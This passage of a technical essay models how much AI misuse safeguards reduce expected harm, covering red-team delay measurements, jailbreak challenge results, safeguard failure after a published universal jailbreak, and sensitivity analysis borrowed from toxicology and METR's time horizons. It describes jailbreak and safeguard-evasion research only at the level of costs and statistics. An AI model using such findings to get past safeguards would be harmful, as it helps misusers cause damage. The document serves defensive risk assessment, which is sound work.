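| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
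| Q | Harmful requests per week that a novice makes to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time lost to the safeguards over r requests | Safeguard tests |

An attempt means that a novice, who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, works towards the harm for more than two weeks.

To measure E(r), the developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. They work through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour. Bans need a separate test, because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and for each of these bans it adds to their total the time a second team needed to replace a banned account. If replacing an account takes 20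 hours, someone who would have been banned three times has 60 hours added.

### From added time to expected harm

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time people are willing to spend. Setting p to p_none, p_pre and p_post in turn gives R_none, the harm with no assistant; R_pre, the harm with an assistant without safeguards; and R_post, the harm with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is R_post − R_none, and the harm the safeguards prevent is R_pre − R_post.

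Nobody estimates p_post directly. The analyst gets it by shifting p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time a novice needs to work through r requests without safeguards. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer. Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a week and the safeguards add 16 hours of work per request, or 0.4 of a 40-hour week. The first 20 requests would take two weeks without safeguards, and the safeguards add eight. The novice therefore has the same chance of success after ten weeks with safeguards as after two weeks without them. Since the safeguards multiply the time needed by five at every stage, p_post(t) = p_pre(t/5).

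The paper's equation for R_none (equation 2) has p_pre where, by the paper's definitions, it should have p_none. This must be a misprint, because with p_pre, any safeguard that slowed users down would give a negative uplift.

### One test result, two very different risks

In an invented example, 30 people a year make an attempt, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The time each person will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks (for simplicity, without the two-week minimum). The safeguards multiply the time needed by five.

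Success might come gradually, with the same chance in every week of work:

p_pre(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.05 per week, λ times the mean time is 0.5, and the integral is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The safeguards divide λ by five, which lowers the risk per attempt to 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%.

Alternatively, success might be impossible before 11 weeks of work and certain afterwards. The share of people who keep working that long is e^(−1.1), which is again 33%. With the safeguards, success would take 55 weeks, and only 0.4% would keep going that long.

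| | Gradual success | Success after a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per attempt, no safeguards | 33% | 33% |
| Risk per attempt, with safeguards | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Yearly harm, no safeguards | $10 million | $10 million |
| Yearly harm, with safeguards | $2.7 million | $0.12 million |
| Yearly harm prevented | $7.3 million | $9.9 million |

Under the two curves, the same test result gives residual risks that differ by a factor of about 22. The harm prevented differs by only about a third, so a developer could justify the cost of these safeguards without knowing which curve is correct. But if it had promised to keep expected harm below $1 million a year, it would meet that limit under one curve and far exceed it under the other. The residual risks differ so much because someone who gives up after a few weeks still has some chance of success on the gradual curve but none on the fixed-time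 curve.

Real tasks probably lie between these extremes. If a task has two equal stages, each completed gradually, and the risk without safeguards is again 33%, the safeguards lower that risk to 4.6%. With five stages, they lower it to 1.8%. Evidence about how many separate stages a task has is therefore useful, even if it doesn't concern safeguards.

The distribution of patience matters too. Suppose the mean is still 10 weeks, but a few people are extremely persistent, so the share still working after t weeks is 1/(1 + t/10)². If the fixed time is set so that the risk without safeguards is 33%, the same fivefold delay leaves a risk of 4.6% instead of 0.4%.

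Averaging the red team's results before using them can also hide most of the risk. If the safeguards slow half of the misusers ninefold and the other half not at all, the average factor is still five. The average risk on the fixed-time curve is then 17%, because almost everyone in the half that isn't slowed who keeps trying for 11 weeks succeeds. E(r) is a distribution, so the analyst should calculate the risk for each red-teamer's curve and then average the risks.

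### Uplift depends on the alternatives

If the task takes ten times as long without the assistant as with an unprotected one, R_none in the example is $1.4 million on the gradual curve and about $500 on the fixed-time curve. The uplift with safeguards is $1.3 million on the gradual curve, about 11 times the $0.12 million on the fixed-time curve. This ratio is smaller than the one for residual risk because, on the gradual curve, about half of the remaining harm would happen even without the assistant.

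A safeguard that multiplied the time by 20 would give a negative uplift in this example. In reality, people would stop using an assistant that slowed them down that much, so the analyst should not let p_post fall below p_none.

Other companies' assistants raise p_none. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading AI models for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is known only to exceed $14,200. An analyst who leaves rival assistants out of p_none credits the safeguards with preventing harm that only moves to another assistant. Including them, however, may make each developer's uplift look small even when every developer's safeguards are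 weak.

### How much time do safeguards add?

In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight forbidden questions from a model protected by an earlier version of its filters. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

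The 50-hour figure leaves out the 335 people who did not finish. Some might have succeeded with more time, while others may have lost interest. Averaging the times of only the four who finished will underestimate how long a typical user needs, but assuming that the others could never have finished will overestimate the protection.

The effect also depends on whether the delay occurs once or recurs with every request. Suppose a misuser in the example loses 50 hours, or 1.25 working weeks, at the start and nothing afterwards. With exponentially distributed patience, a one-off delay of c weeks multiplies the risk by e^(−c/10), whatever the success curve, so the risk falls from 33% to 29% on both curves. The factor of 22 arises because the delay in the main example grows with the number of requests. Anthropic's results suggest that real delays are a mixture of the two, since even people who had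 answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

The measurements are rough. In the similar tests that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, participants report their own hours, and an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. Treating such an answer as fully helpful is cautious because it overstates the risk. Extrapolating to more tries than the red team made requires another curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the relation between success and number of tries is sometimes a power law and sometimes an exponential.

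### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that analysts can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| 1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Understates the risk if there are faster routes |
| 2. The number of attempts is fixed, and they start evenly over time | Understates it if the assistant attracts more people; overstates it if safeguards put people off |
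| 3. Attempts are independent | Understates it if people share ways around the safeguards |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Understates it if the assistant also increases the damage or the number of attempts |
| 5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Understates it if they can switch to requests that the safeguards block less well |
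| 6. Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more | Depends on the number chosen |

Most of these assumptions are not conservative on their own, so the analyst has to compensate with cautious inputs, such as a high number of attempts. The design of the red-team test is more clearly cautious, because red-teamers are more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources, and may tackle the easiest requests first, whereas a real misuser needs particular answers in a particular order.

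The two-week minimum excludes the cases where safeguards help least. Anthropic expects misusers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says it is uncertain whether a short exchange could give a novice a useful plan. It accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Clymer and colleagues likewise say their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that require few requests.

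Assumption 4 conflicts with other risk models. In SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success all contributed to the extra harm from AI. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks covers the human effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, but also how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily attackers can find it. An analyst can partly allow for such effects by using a different a or D for each scenario.

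To stay cautious, Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for the number of requests, Q. That makes sense when testing how quickly the developer fixes weaknesses, because the red team can then make more requests before each fix. In the equation for p_post, however, a low Q is the cautious choice, because each extra request adds to the misuser's time and so makes the safeguards look stronger. If novices in the example make 5 requests a week instead of 10 and progress just as fast, the safeguards multiply the time needed by three instead of five. The risk per attempt is then 14% instead of 9.1% on the gradual curve, and 3.7% instead of 0.4% on the fixed-time curve.

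Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is generally better than having no model, but advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that combining many conservative choices can lead to false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards can lose their effect after release, for instance when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case to find out how quickly a developer would have to respond. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working. The simulation makes three assumptions:

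- From that day, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards.
- How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on its current level and on the assistant.
- The failure does not change how many attempts people make or when they start.

If the safeguards fail while someone is partway through an attempt, the simulation finds the point on p_pre with the same chance of success and continues from there. On the gradual curve, a person who has worked against the safeguards for 10 weeks has a 9.5% chance of having succeeded, which an unhindered user would reach in two weeks. Five weeks after the safeguards fail, this person's chance is 30%, the same as an unhindered user's after seven weeks. It would be 14% if the safeguards had held. The paper's pseudo-code would return 39% because it adds the original 9.5% to a figure that already includes it. Anyone reusing the code would need to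 remove that term.

The procedure does not work on the fixed-time curve. The chance of success there is zero after one week and still zero after 50 weeks, so it can't be used to measure a person's progress. The analyst has to track the share of the work completed instead.

In the paper's illustration, three months pass between the failure and the moment when the risk exceeds the developer's limit, so a promise to respond within one month is good enough. That conclusion also depends on the curve. If success is gradual, everyone already at work in the example becomes five times as likely to succeed in any given week, and expected harm jumps from a yearly rate of $2.7 million to $13.6 million before settling at $10 million. If success takes a fixed time, the rate rises from $0.12 million to $0.6 million at once and to about $3 million after four weeks. The paper's pseudo-code can also make a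 rise look slower than it is, because it counts each success on the day the attempt ends, even if the person succeeded earlier.

### When a newer model needs fewer requests

A developer might test its safeguards on one assistant and then put the same safeguards on a more capable successor. Suppose the task takes 110 requests over 11 weeks with the old assistant, and the safeguards add 16 hours per request, or 44 weeks in total. The successor gives more complete answers, so the task takes only 11 requests and 5.5 weeks. The same safeguards now add 4.4 weeks, for a total of 9.9 weeks instead of 55. On the fixed-time curve, the risk per attempt rises from 0.4% to 37%, although a red team would measure the same 16 hours per request on both assistants. On the gradual curve, the risk rises from 9.1% to 36%. The two curves nearly agree for the successor because the safeguards have little effect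 on either.

Models are doing more work without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped write the safety case, built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it unaided in just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test measured only capability. But the result suggests that one instruction could replace a long series of requests.

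In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). If the number of requests a task needs falls in proportion, it would drop by a factor of ten in about 16 months, but there is no direct evidence that it does. One request to an agent can also start hours of activity, which gives a monitor more chances to notice misuse, so the time lost per request might increase.

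The time lost per request can also change between models, in either direction. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, and getting past their safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work for one and more than seven hours for the other. Across systems, it found almost no relationship between general capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Improvements in one domain may not extend to others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the study behind FAR.AI's ranking, compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. For biology, an expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in the older version and none in the newer one. In each of the other four domains, it found about as many in the newer version as in the older one, or more.

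Even for one developer's filters, an old measurement may not apply to the released product. Anthropic notes that the filters it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and were designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that developers may need to keep revisiting their assumptions as capabilities change. For each new model, a developer would have to remeasure how long the safeguards delay each request and how many requests the task takes.

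## Sensitivity analysis and how to report the uncertainty

In the misuse calculation, the same red-team result gave residual risks that differed by a factor of about 22, depending on whether success is assumed to come gradually or after a fixed time. More red-teaming would have measured the delay more precisely but would not have closed that gap. Analysts find such gaps through sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the data, inputs and assumptions behind a prediction and see how much the prediction changes.

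### What a confidence interval leaves out

The invented example with four curves shows where the uncertainty comes from. In tests of earlier systems, 2% of users completed a dangerous task at a dose of 4 and 8% did at a dose of 8. A strict filter would lower the new system's dose from 12 to 2, and the developer has set a limit of 0.75%.

| Source of uncertainty | In the example | Does the usual interval include it? |
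|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | How many of the tested users happened to succeed | Yes |
| Parameters | The constants of the curve, and inputs such as the dose the filter leaves | Only the fitted constants |
| Functional form | Which curve connects dose and risk | No |
| Transfer | Whether a dose of 2 does as much harm with the new system as with the old ones | No |

Suppose evaluators had tested 5,000 users at each of the two doses. An analyst who chose one curve and calculated the usual 95% interval would report one row of this table:

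| Curve | Risk at dose 2 | 95% interval | Meets the limit? | Risk removed from dose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-linear | 0% | 0–0% | Yes | 14 points |
| Power law | 0.50% | 0.34–0.75% | Yes, just | 17.5 points |
| Exponential | 1.00% | 0.74–1.34% | No | 31 points |
| Logistic | 0.98% | 0.73–1.32% | No | 26 points |

The threshold-linear curve's interval has zero width because nearly every such line that fits the data reaches zero before dose 2. A reader who took a narrow interval as a sign of good evidence would trust this curve most, even though its prediction depends on a threshold that nobody has observed.

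The simplest remedy is to report the whole table. The developer can then see that the filter lowers risk by at least 14 points under all four curves, and that the data are not enough to determine whether it meets the limit. But the range covers only the curves the analyst thought of.

### Bounds that need no curve

An analyst can also do without curves and ask what the two results imply under weaker assumptions.

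| Assumption | Dose 2 | Dose 6 | Dose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher dose never lowers the risk | 0–2% | 2–8% | At least 8% |
| In addition, the risk is zero at dose zero and each extra unit adds at least as much risk as the one before | 0–1% | 3–5% | At least 14% |

The extra condition on the curve's shape is convexity. A convex curve cannot lie above a straight line drawn between two of its points, so the risk at dose 2 is at most 1%, halfway between 0% and 2%. The curve also cannot flatten after dose 8, so the risk at dose 12 is at least 14%.

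We can't tell under either set of assumptions whether the filter meets the limit. But the filter removes at least 6 points of risk if we assume only that a higher dose never lowers the risk, and at least 13 points if we add the other conditions. A developer that only has to decide whether the filter is worth using may need only these lower bounds.

The extra conditions can be wrong. Convexity rules out the Hill curve from the earlier section, because that curve levels off and gives only 9.5% at dose 12. If 0.5% of users succeed without any AI, the range at dose 2 becomes 0.5–1.25%.

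Economists use a related method when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, start from a researcher's assumed probability distribution, consider every distribution within a chosen distance of it, and find the smallest and largest predictions. They point out that such predictions are often about the tails of a distribution, which the data do not show.

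The patience of misusers has such a tail. In the misuse calculation, the fixed-time curve gave a risk of 0.4% per attempt if patience followed an exponential distribution. Suppose the analyst trusts that distribution for 95% of misusers and knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, all of the 5% persist and the risk per attempt is 5.4%, about 13 times the original estimate.

### Averaging the curves

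Model averaging gives a single answer. With equal weights, the risk at dose 2 in the example is

(0 + 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.62%

If each of the four curves is equally likely to be right, the expected risk is 0.62%. This is below the 0.75% limit, although two of the curves put the risk above it. The filter therefore passes if the developer has promised to keep the expected risk below 0.75%. If the developer has promised to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.75%, the filter fails, because there is a 50% chance that the true curve is one of the two above the limit.

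Analysts usually base the weights on how well each curve fits. A common choice uses the Akaike information criterion, the score that Fukui used to look for a threshold:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

w_k = exp(−AIC_k / 2) / Σ_i exp(−AIC_i / 2)

L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, p is the number of fitted constants, and w_k is the weight of curve k. A curve whose AIC is 2 points worse than another's gets about 37% as much weight.

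To calculate Bayesian weights, the analyst multiplies their prior probability for each curve by how well the curve predicted the data, averaged over all the values its constants might have had. This average requires a prior distribution for the constants as well. According to one comment in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Model averaging workshop discussant responses* (2015), vague priors can distort the results.

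All four curves in the example have two constants and pass exactly through both points, so they have the same AIC and each gets a weight of 25%. If 9 of 200 users (4.5%) then succeeded at dose 6 and we reweighted the curves without refitting them, the weights would be between 24% and 26%, and the average risk at dose 2 would still be 0.62%. We can therefore learn little about the risk at dose 2 from how well a curve fits inside the tested range.

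Curves that fit real data about equally well can also give very different estimates. *Risks for human health related to the presence of pyrrolizidine alkaloids*, a European assessment of plant toxins in foods such as honey and tea, fitted seven curves to one set of results and accepted five. The AIC values of the accepted curves differed by only about half a point, and their weights ranged from 16% to 22%. Their lower limits for the dose that adds a 10% risk ranged from 0.65 to 117 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, a factor of 180.

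The choice of curves can matter more than their weights. Without the threshold-linear curve, the average risk at dose 2 in the example rises to 0.83%, which exceeds the limit. If the analyst keeps that curve but counts the exponential and logistic curves as one, because they are almost identical at low doses, the average falls to 0.50%. Near-duplicates had a similar influence in *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol*, which concerns a food contaminant. The logistic and probit curves, which have nearly the same shape, together received 39% of the weight. Their lower limits were about 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, whereas those of the other accepted curves were 0.15 to 0.59.

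### How toxicologists set a safe dose

Toxicologists now use these methods routinely. They used to look for the highest tested dose with no observed harmful effect. Jensen, Kluxen and colleagues (2020) explain in *bmd*, a paper on software for this work, that the older approach rewards poor experiments, because a small or noisy study is less likely to detect harm and so tends to give a higher "safe" dose. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests a safeguard on 20 people, sees none of them succeed, and calls the remaining dose safe.

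In the newer approach, toxicologists choose a small increase in risk, called the benchmark response, and use a fitted dose-response curve to find the dose that causes it, called the benchmark dose. Regulators start from the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that dose, called the BMDL. For yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours, a common benchmark response is 10%, because experiments can usually detect an effect of that size.

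The four-curve example shows why it helps to stay near the data:

| Added risk | Threshold-linear | Power law | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | Dose 3.3 | Dose 2.8 | Dose 3.2 | Dose 3.1 |
| 0.1 percentage points | Dose 2.7 | Dose 0.9 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.5 |

The curves nearly agree on the dose that adds one point of risk, but differ by a factor of five on the dose that adds a tenth of a point. Wheeler and Bailer (2007), in *Properties of Model-Averaged BMDLs*, found a similar pattern when they fitted nine curves to data on lung tumours in rats exposed to titanium dioxide dust. The benchmark doses for a 10% risk ranged from 0.80 to 1.04, and those for a 1% risk ranged from 0.08 to about 0.51.

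Regulators divide the benchmark dose by uncertainty factors to get a dose that people may safely take in. For example, they divide by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the test animals. The factor of 10 is a convention, and White and colleagues report that its main advantage over a fitted curve is that it makes the uncertainty of any extrapolation to low doses obvious.

Extrapolating from earlier AI systems to a new one resembles extrapolating from rats to people, but there is no agreed factor for it. A developer could derive one from the errors in its own past forecasts. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, for instance, were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Even a factor of two would reverse the power-law result in the example, because it raises the risk at dose 2 from 0.5% to 1%.

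Toxicologists also have rules for when a result is too uncertain to use. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2023) considers a BMDL unsuitable if the benchmark dose is more than 20 times the BMDL, if the upper limit is more than 50 times the BMDL, or if the benchmark dose is ten times lower than the lowest dose tested. It advises against adjusting the model afterwards to get a better-looking limit.

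The statistical method can change the limit as much as the data do. Brunken, Vieira Silva and Öberg (2025), in *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization*, reanalysed a study of monkeys given PFOS, a long-lasting industrial chemical. For a 5% change in one type of cholesterol, standard averaging gave a lower limit of 61 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum and an upper limit 550 times as high. Bayesian averaging gave a lower limit of 5,802 and an upper limit 17 times as high. Brunken and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method partly because its results are more stable. But a narrower interval may come more from the priors than from the data, so an analyst who uses this method should also report results under other priors.

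### How often averaging works

A 95% limit should be on the safe side of the truth in 95% of experiments. The true curve for a real chemical is unknown, so statisticians check this by simulating experiments from a curve they have chosen and counting how often each method's limit falls on the safe side.

Wheeler and Bailer did this for 54 true curves. In each simulated experiment, 50 animals received each of four doses. They averaged the fitted curves using AIC-type weights. To find the limit, they generated 2,000 bootstrap data sets from the averaged curve, refitted everything each time, and took the 5th percentile of the resulting benchmark doses. For a 10% benchmark response and a set of three flexible curves, this limit reached the 95% target under 34 of the 54 true curves. The limit from the single best-fitting curve reached it under only 9, and the average of the curves' separate limits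 reached it under 15.

Averaging did worst when the true curve was nearly a straight line. With few animals and a low risk, the low-dose groups often have fewer cases than expected, so the data seem to bend upward. Flexible curves follow the bend and underestimate the risk at low doses. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, would give an analyst even less information. Wheeler and Bailer suggest giving straight-line curves extra weight as a hedge, and leaving out only curves that the biology rules out.

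The extrapolation to a 1% risk was also unreliable. For some true curves, intervals from the set of three curves contained the true value only about 76% of the time, compared with close to 95% for a set of seven. At a 10% risk, however, adding the four less flexible curves often made the results worse, so no set was best at both risk levels.

In *Simulation-based assessment of model selection criteria during the application of benchmark dose*, Yoshii, Nishiura and colleagues (2020) compared averaging with a deliberately cautious rule of fitting nine curves and using the lowest limit. They simulated data from curves fitted to three real experiments on rats.

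| Share of limits on the safe side | 13 rats per dose | 6 rats per dose | 48 rats per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest limit of the nine curves | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Average of the three best-fitting curves | 99.8% | 66.7% | 93.9% |
| Best-fitting curve only | 88.4% | 66.7% | 89.0% |

The cautious rule almost never gave an unsafe limit, but with six rats per dose, the mean squared distance between its limits and the correct limit was about five times as large as with averaging. Yoshii and colleagues recommend averaging the three best curves as a general rule because it never performed worst. But the middle column shows that with very little data, averaged limits with a stated confidence of 95% were safe only two times out of three.

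These simulations test whether a method works when the curve is unknown. The simulated animals all come from the same population, so the results don't measure the error from applying an old curve to a new system. Analysts need the prediction intervals and backtests described earlier to estimate that error.

### How far an assumption must move

Analysts can use tipping-point analysis to work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the decision. In the example, the exponential and logistic curves together have 50% of the weight, and the strict filter meets the limit on average. It would no longer do so if their combined weight rose above about 68%.

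The transfer assumption also has a tipping point. If each answer from the new system is worth k answers from the old ones, a nominal dose of 2 acts like a dose of 2k. The risk reaches 0.75% when k is 1.22 on the power curve and 1.58 on the threshold-linear curve. So even if the power curve is right, the filter fails once answers become 22% more useful. That margin is small compared with the jump from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 in the virus-reconstruction results listed by Vaccaro and colleagues.

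A developer can also use tipping points to improve the safeguard. The curves reach the 0.75% limit at doses of 3.17 (threshold-linear), 2.45 (power law), 1.26 (logistic) and 1.17 (exponential). A filter that reduced the dose to 1.1 would meet the limit on all four, so the developer would not need to know which curve is right.

Testing only small changes to an assumption can give false reassurance. On the threshold-linear curve, raising the dose from 2 to 2.5 does not change the risk, so an analyst who tried only that would conclude that the dose does not matter, even though the risk is 2% at a dose of 4. For this reason, Christensen and Connault argue for checking large changes as well as small ones whenever the model is nonlinear.

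### Simulating the uncertainties together

Unlike changing one assumption at a time, a Monte Carlo simulation (the method in SaferAI's last step) can show how much each assumption contributes to the overall uncertainty when all of them are uncertain. The simulation can draw one of the four curves at random, each with equal probability, along with the other inputs.

In the example, we assume that the four curves are equally likely and that the effective dose after filtering is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The dose varies because the filter may work better or worse than planned and the new system's answers may be more or less useful. In each run, the computer also simulates new test results for 5,000 users at doses 4 and 8 and refits the curve. Without sampling error, 5 of the 12 combinations of curve and dose break the 0.75% limit.

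Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The index of input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the predicted risk. To calculate it, the analyst fixes X_i at one value, averages the risk over all the other inputs, repeats this for each value of X_i, and measures how much the averages vary. In the example, the shares are roughly as follows:

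| Input | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of curve | 52% |
| Effective dose | 37% |
| Sampling error | 8% |
| Curve and dose acting together | 3% |

The usual confidence interval would cover only the source of uncertainty that accounts for 8% of the variance if it were calculated for a single curve and a single dose.

The shares depend on the ranges the analyst enters. If the effective dose could only be 1.75, 2 or 2.25, the choice of curve would account for about 90% of the variance. Treating the curve as random is also a choice, since in reality one curve is right or none is. The indices are useful for deciding what to study next, but they are a poor guide to the chance of a disaster, because lower-than-expected harm adds to the variance just as higher-than-expected harm does.

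### METR's time horizons

The best public example of this kind of analysis in AI concerns capability. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This comes from a dose-response curve in which the dose is the length of the task and the response is the model's success rate:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR fits h and β separately for each model, using about 230 tasks.

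METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a correction made that March. The fitting procedure had included a regularisation penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR now regards the penalty as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

Recent models were affected most because they succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks in the data. Suppose the data show that a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. With β = 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. With β = 0.65, it reaches 50% at 8.4 hours, or 16% less. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours, so there is little evidence from longer tasks to correct a wrong slope.

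METR then tried about ten other curves on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon differed by a factor of 2. The standard logistic curve gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and most alternatives gave a shorter one.

Very easy tasks had a large influence. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so occasional failures make the fitted curve shallower. To demonstrate this, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Results at harmless doses can likewise distort a fitted curve's estimates of harm at dangerous doses.

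METR also tested how well each curve predicted groups of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best. Going by METR's figures, this curve puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the standard estimate.

| Source of uncertainty | 50% horizon of recent models | 80% horizon | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
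| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not stated separately | Yes |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher | No |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) | No |

Errors in task lengths are errors in the dose, and they flatten the fitted slope. METR found that 80% of its estimates of how long people take on a task were within a factor of 4 of the true time. To correct for these errors, it added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, and four different curves now gave results between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. METR warns against relying on these numbers because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

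Most of the alternatives stayed inside METR's published intervals, which are very wide because they allow for a different choice of tasks. The choice of curve therefore matters less here than in the four-curve example, where the decision depends on a dose far below the data. But the corrections mostly go in the same direction, which random errors would not. The standard fit probably overstated the length of task a model can do half the time and understated the length it can do reliably, so a developer worried about long attacks that a model can carry out reliably would have underestimated the risk.

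Readers may still take the numbers too literally. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon measure's main authors said that many people overstate its precision. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, one contributor judged that the 80% horizons already depend mostly on prior assumptions.

### Choosing the next test

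The next test should separate curves that lead to different decisions. In the example, the developer needs to distinguish the power curve, which predicts a risk within the limit, from the logistic curve, which predicts a risk above it. By the usual statistical standards, this would take about 2,100 users at dose 2, 16,000 at dose 6, or 160 at dose 12. If 12 of 40 users succeeded at dose 12, the exponential and logistic curves would together have about 90% of the weight, and the average risk at dose 2 would rise from 0.62% to 0.93%.

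The cheap test at dose 12 can be used to estimate the risk at dose 2 only if one of the four curves is right, whereas a test at dose 2 measures that risk directly. A sensible plan is to run the test at dose 12 first, and then the more expensive one at dose 2 if the developer intends to claim that the limit is met.

The value of a test depends on what the developer would do with the result. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $4 million, releasing the system without it causes $10 million in expected harm if the risk is above the limit, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Releasing without the safeguard then costs $5 million on average, so the developer should buy it. If the developer knew the true risk, it would buy the safeguard only half the time, at an average cost of $2 million. Perfect information therefore saves $2 million, and no real test can be worth more than that. If the expected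 harm were only $3 million, the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing.

In toxicology, *Potential Uncertainty Reduction in Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Estimates* (2011) presents a method for estimating in advance how much an additional dose group would reduce the uncertainty in a model-averaged estimate. An evaluator planning a second trial of AI uplift could use it to choose which level of access to test.

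### The cost of caution

Analysts often respond to uncertainty by making every input pessimistic, which Clymer and colleagues warned can cause false alarms. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, and each has a 5% chance of being more than twice its best estimate. Doubling all five multiplies the risk by 32. But if the factors follow log-normal distributions, there is a 5% chance that the product is more than 4.7 times its best estimate, so doubling every factor gives a figure almost seven times the 95% limit.

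A false alarm may lead a developer to delay a useful system, block harmless requests, or spend money on a safeguard when that money would have done more good elsewhere. If false alarms are frequent, people may also stop taking alarms seriously. But missing a real danger can do far more harm, and when the harm would be catastrophic, caution is clearly the better choice. With the costs above, the extra safeguard pays for itself once the chance of a breach exceeds 4/10, or 40%. If a breach cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.4%.

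It seems better to use best estimates with realistic ranges throughout the calculation and add one margin of safety at the end, where readers can see it. The margin must also suit the claim, so the analyst should report a high estimate of the residual risk when arguing that a system is safe enough, and a low estimate of the harm prevented when arguing that a safety measure is worth its cost. In the example, the exponential curve gives a cautious estimate for the safety claim (1.0% at dose 2) but the least cautious estimate of the benefit among the four curves (31 points).

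### A checklist for reporting

White and colleagues describe a useful goal, which is to be able to say that the risk does not exceed a given level for a given percentile of people, with a stated degree of confidence. A report on an AI safety measure could work towards this by including the following:

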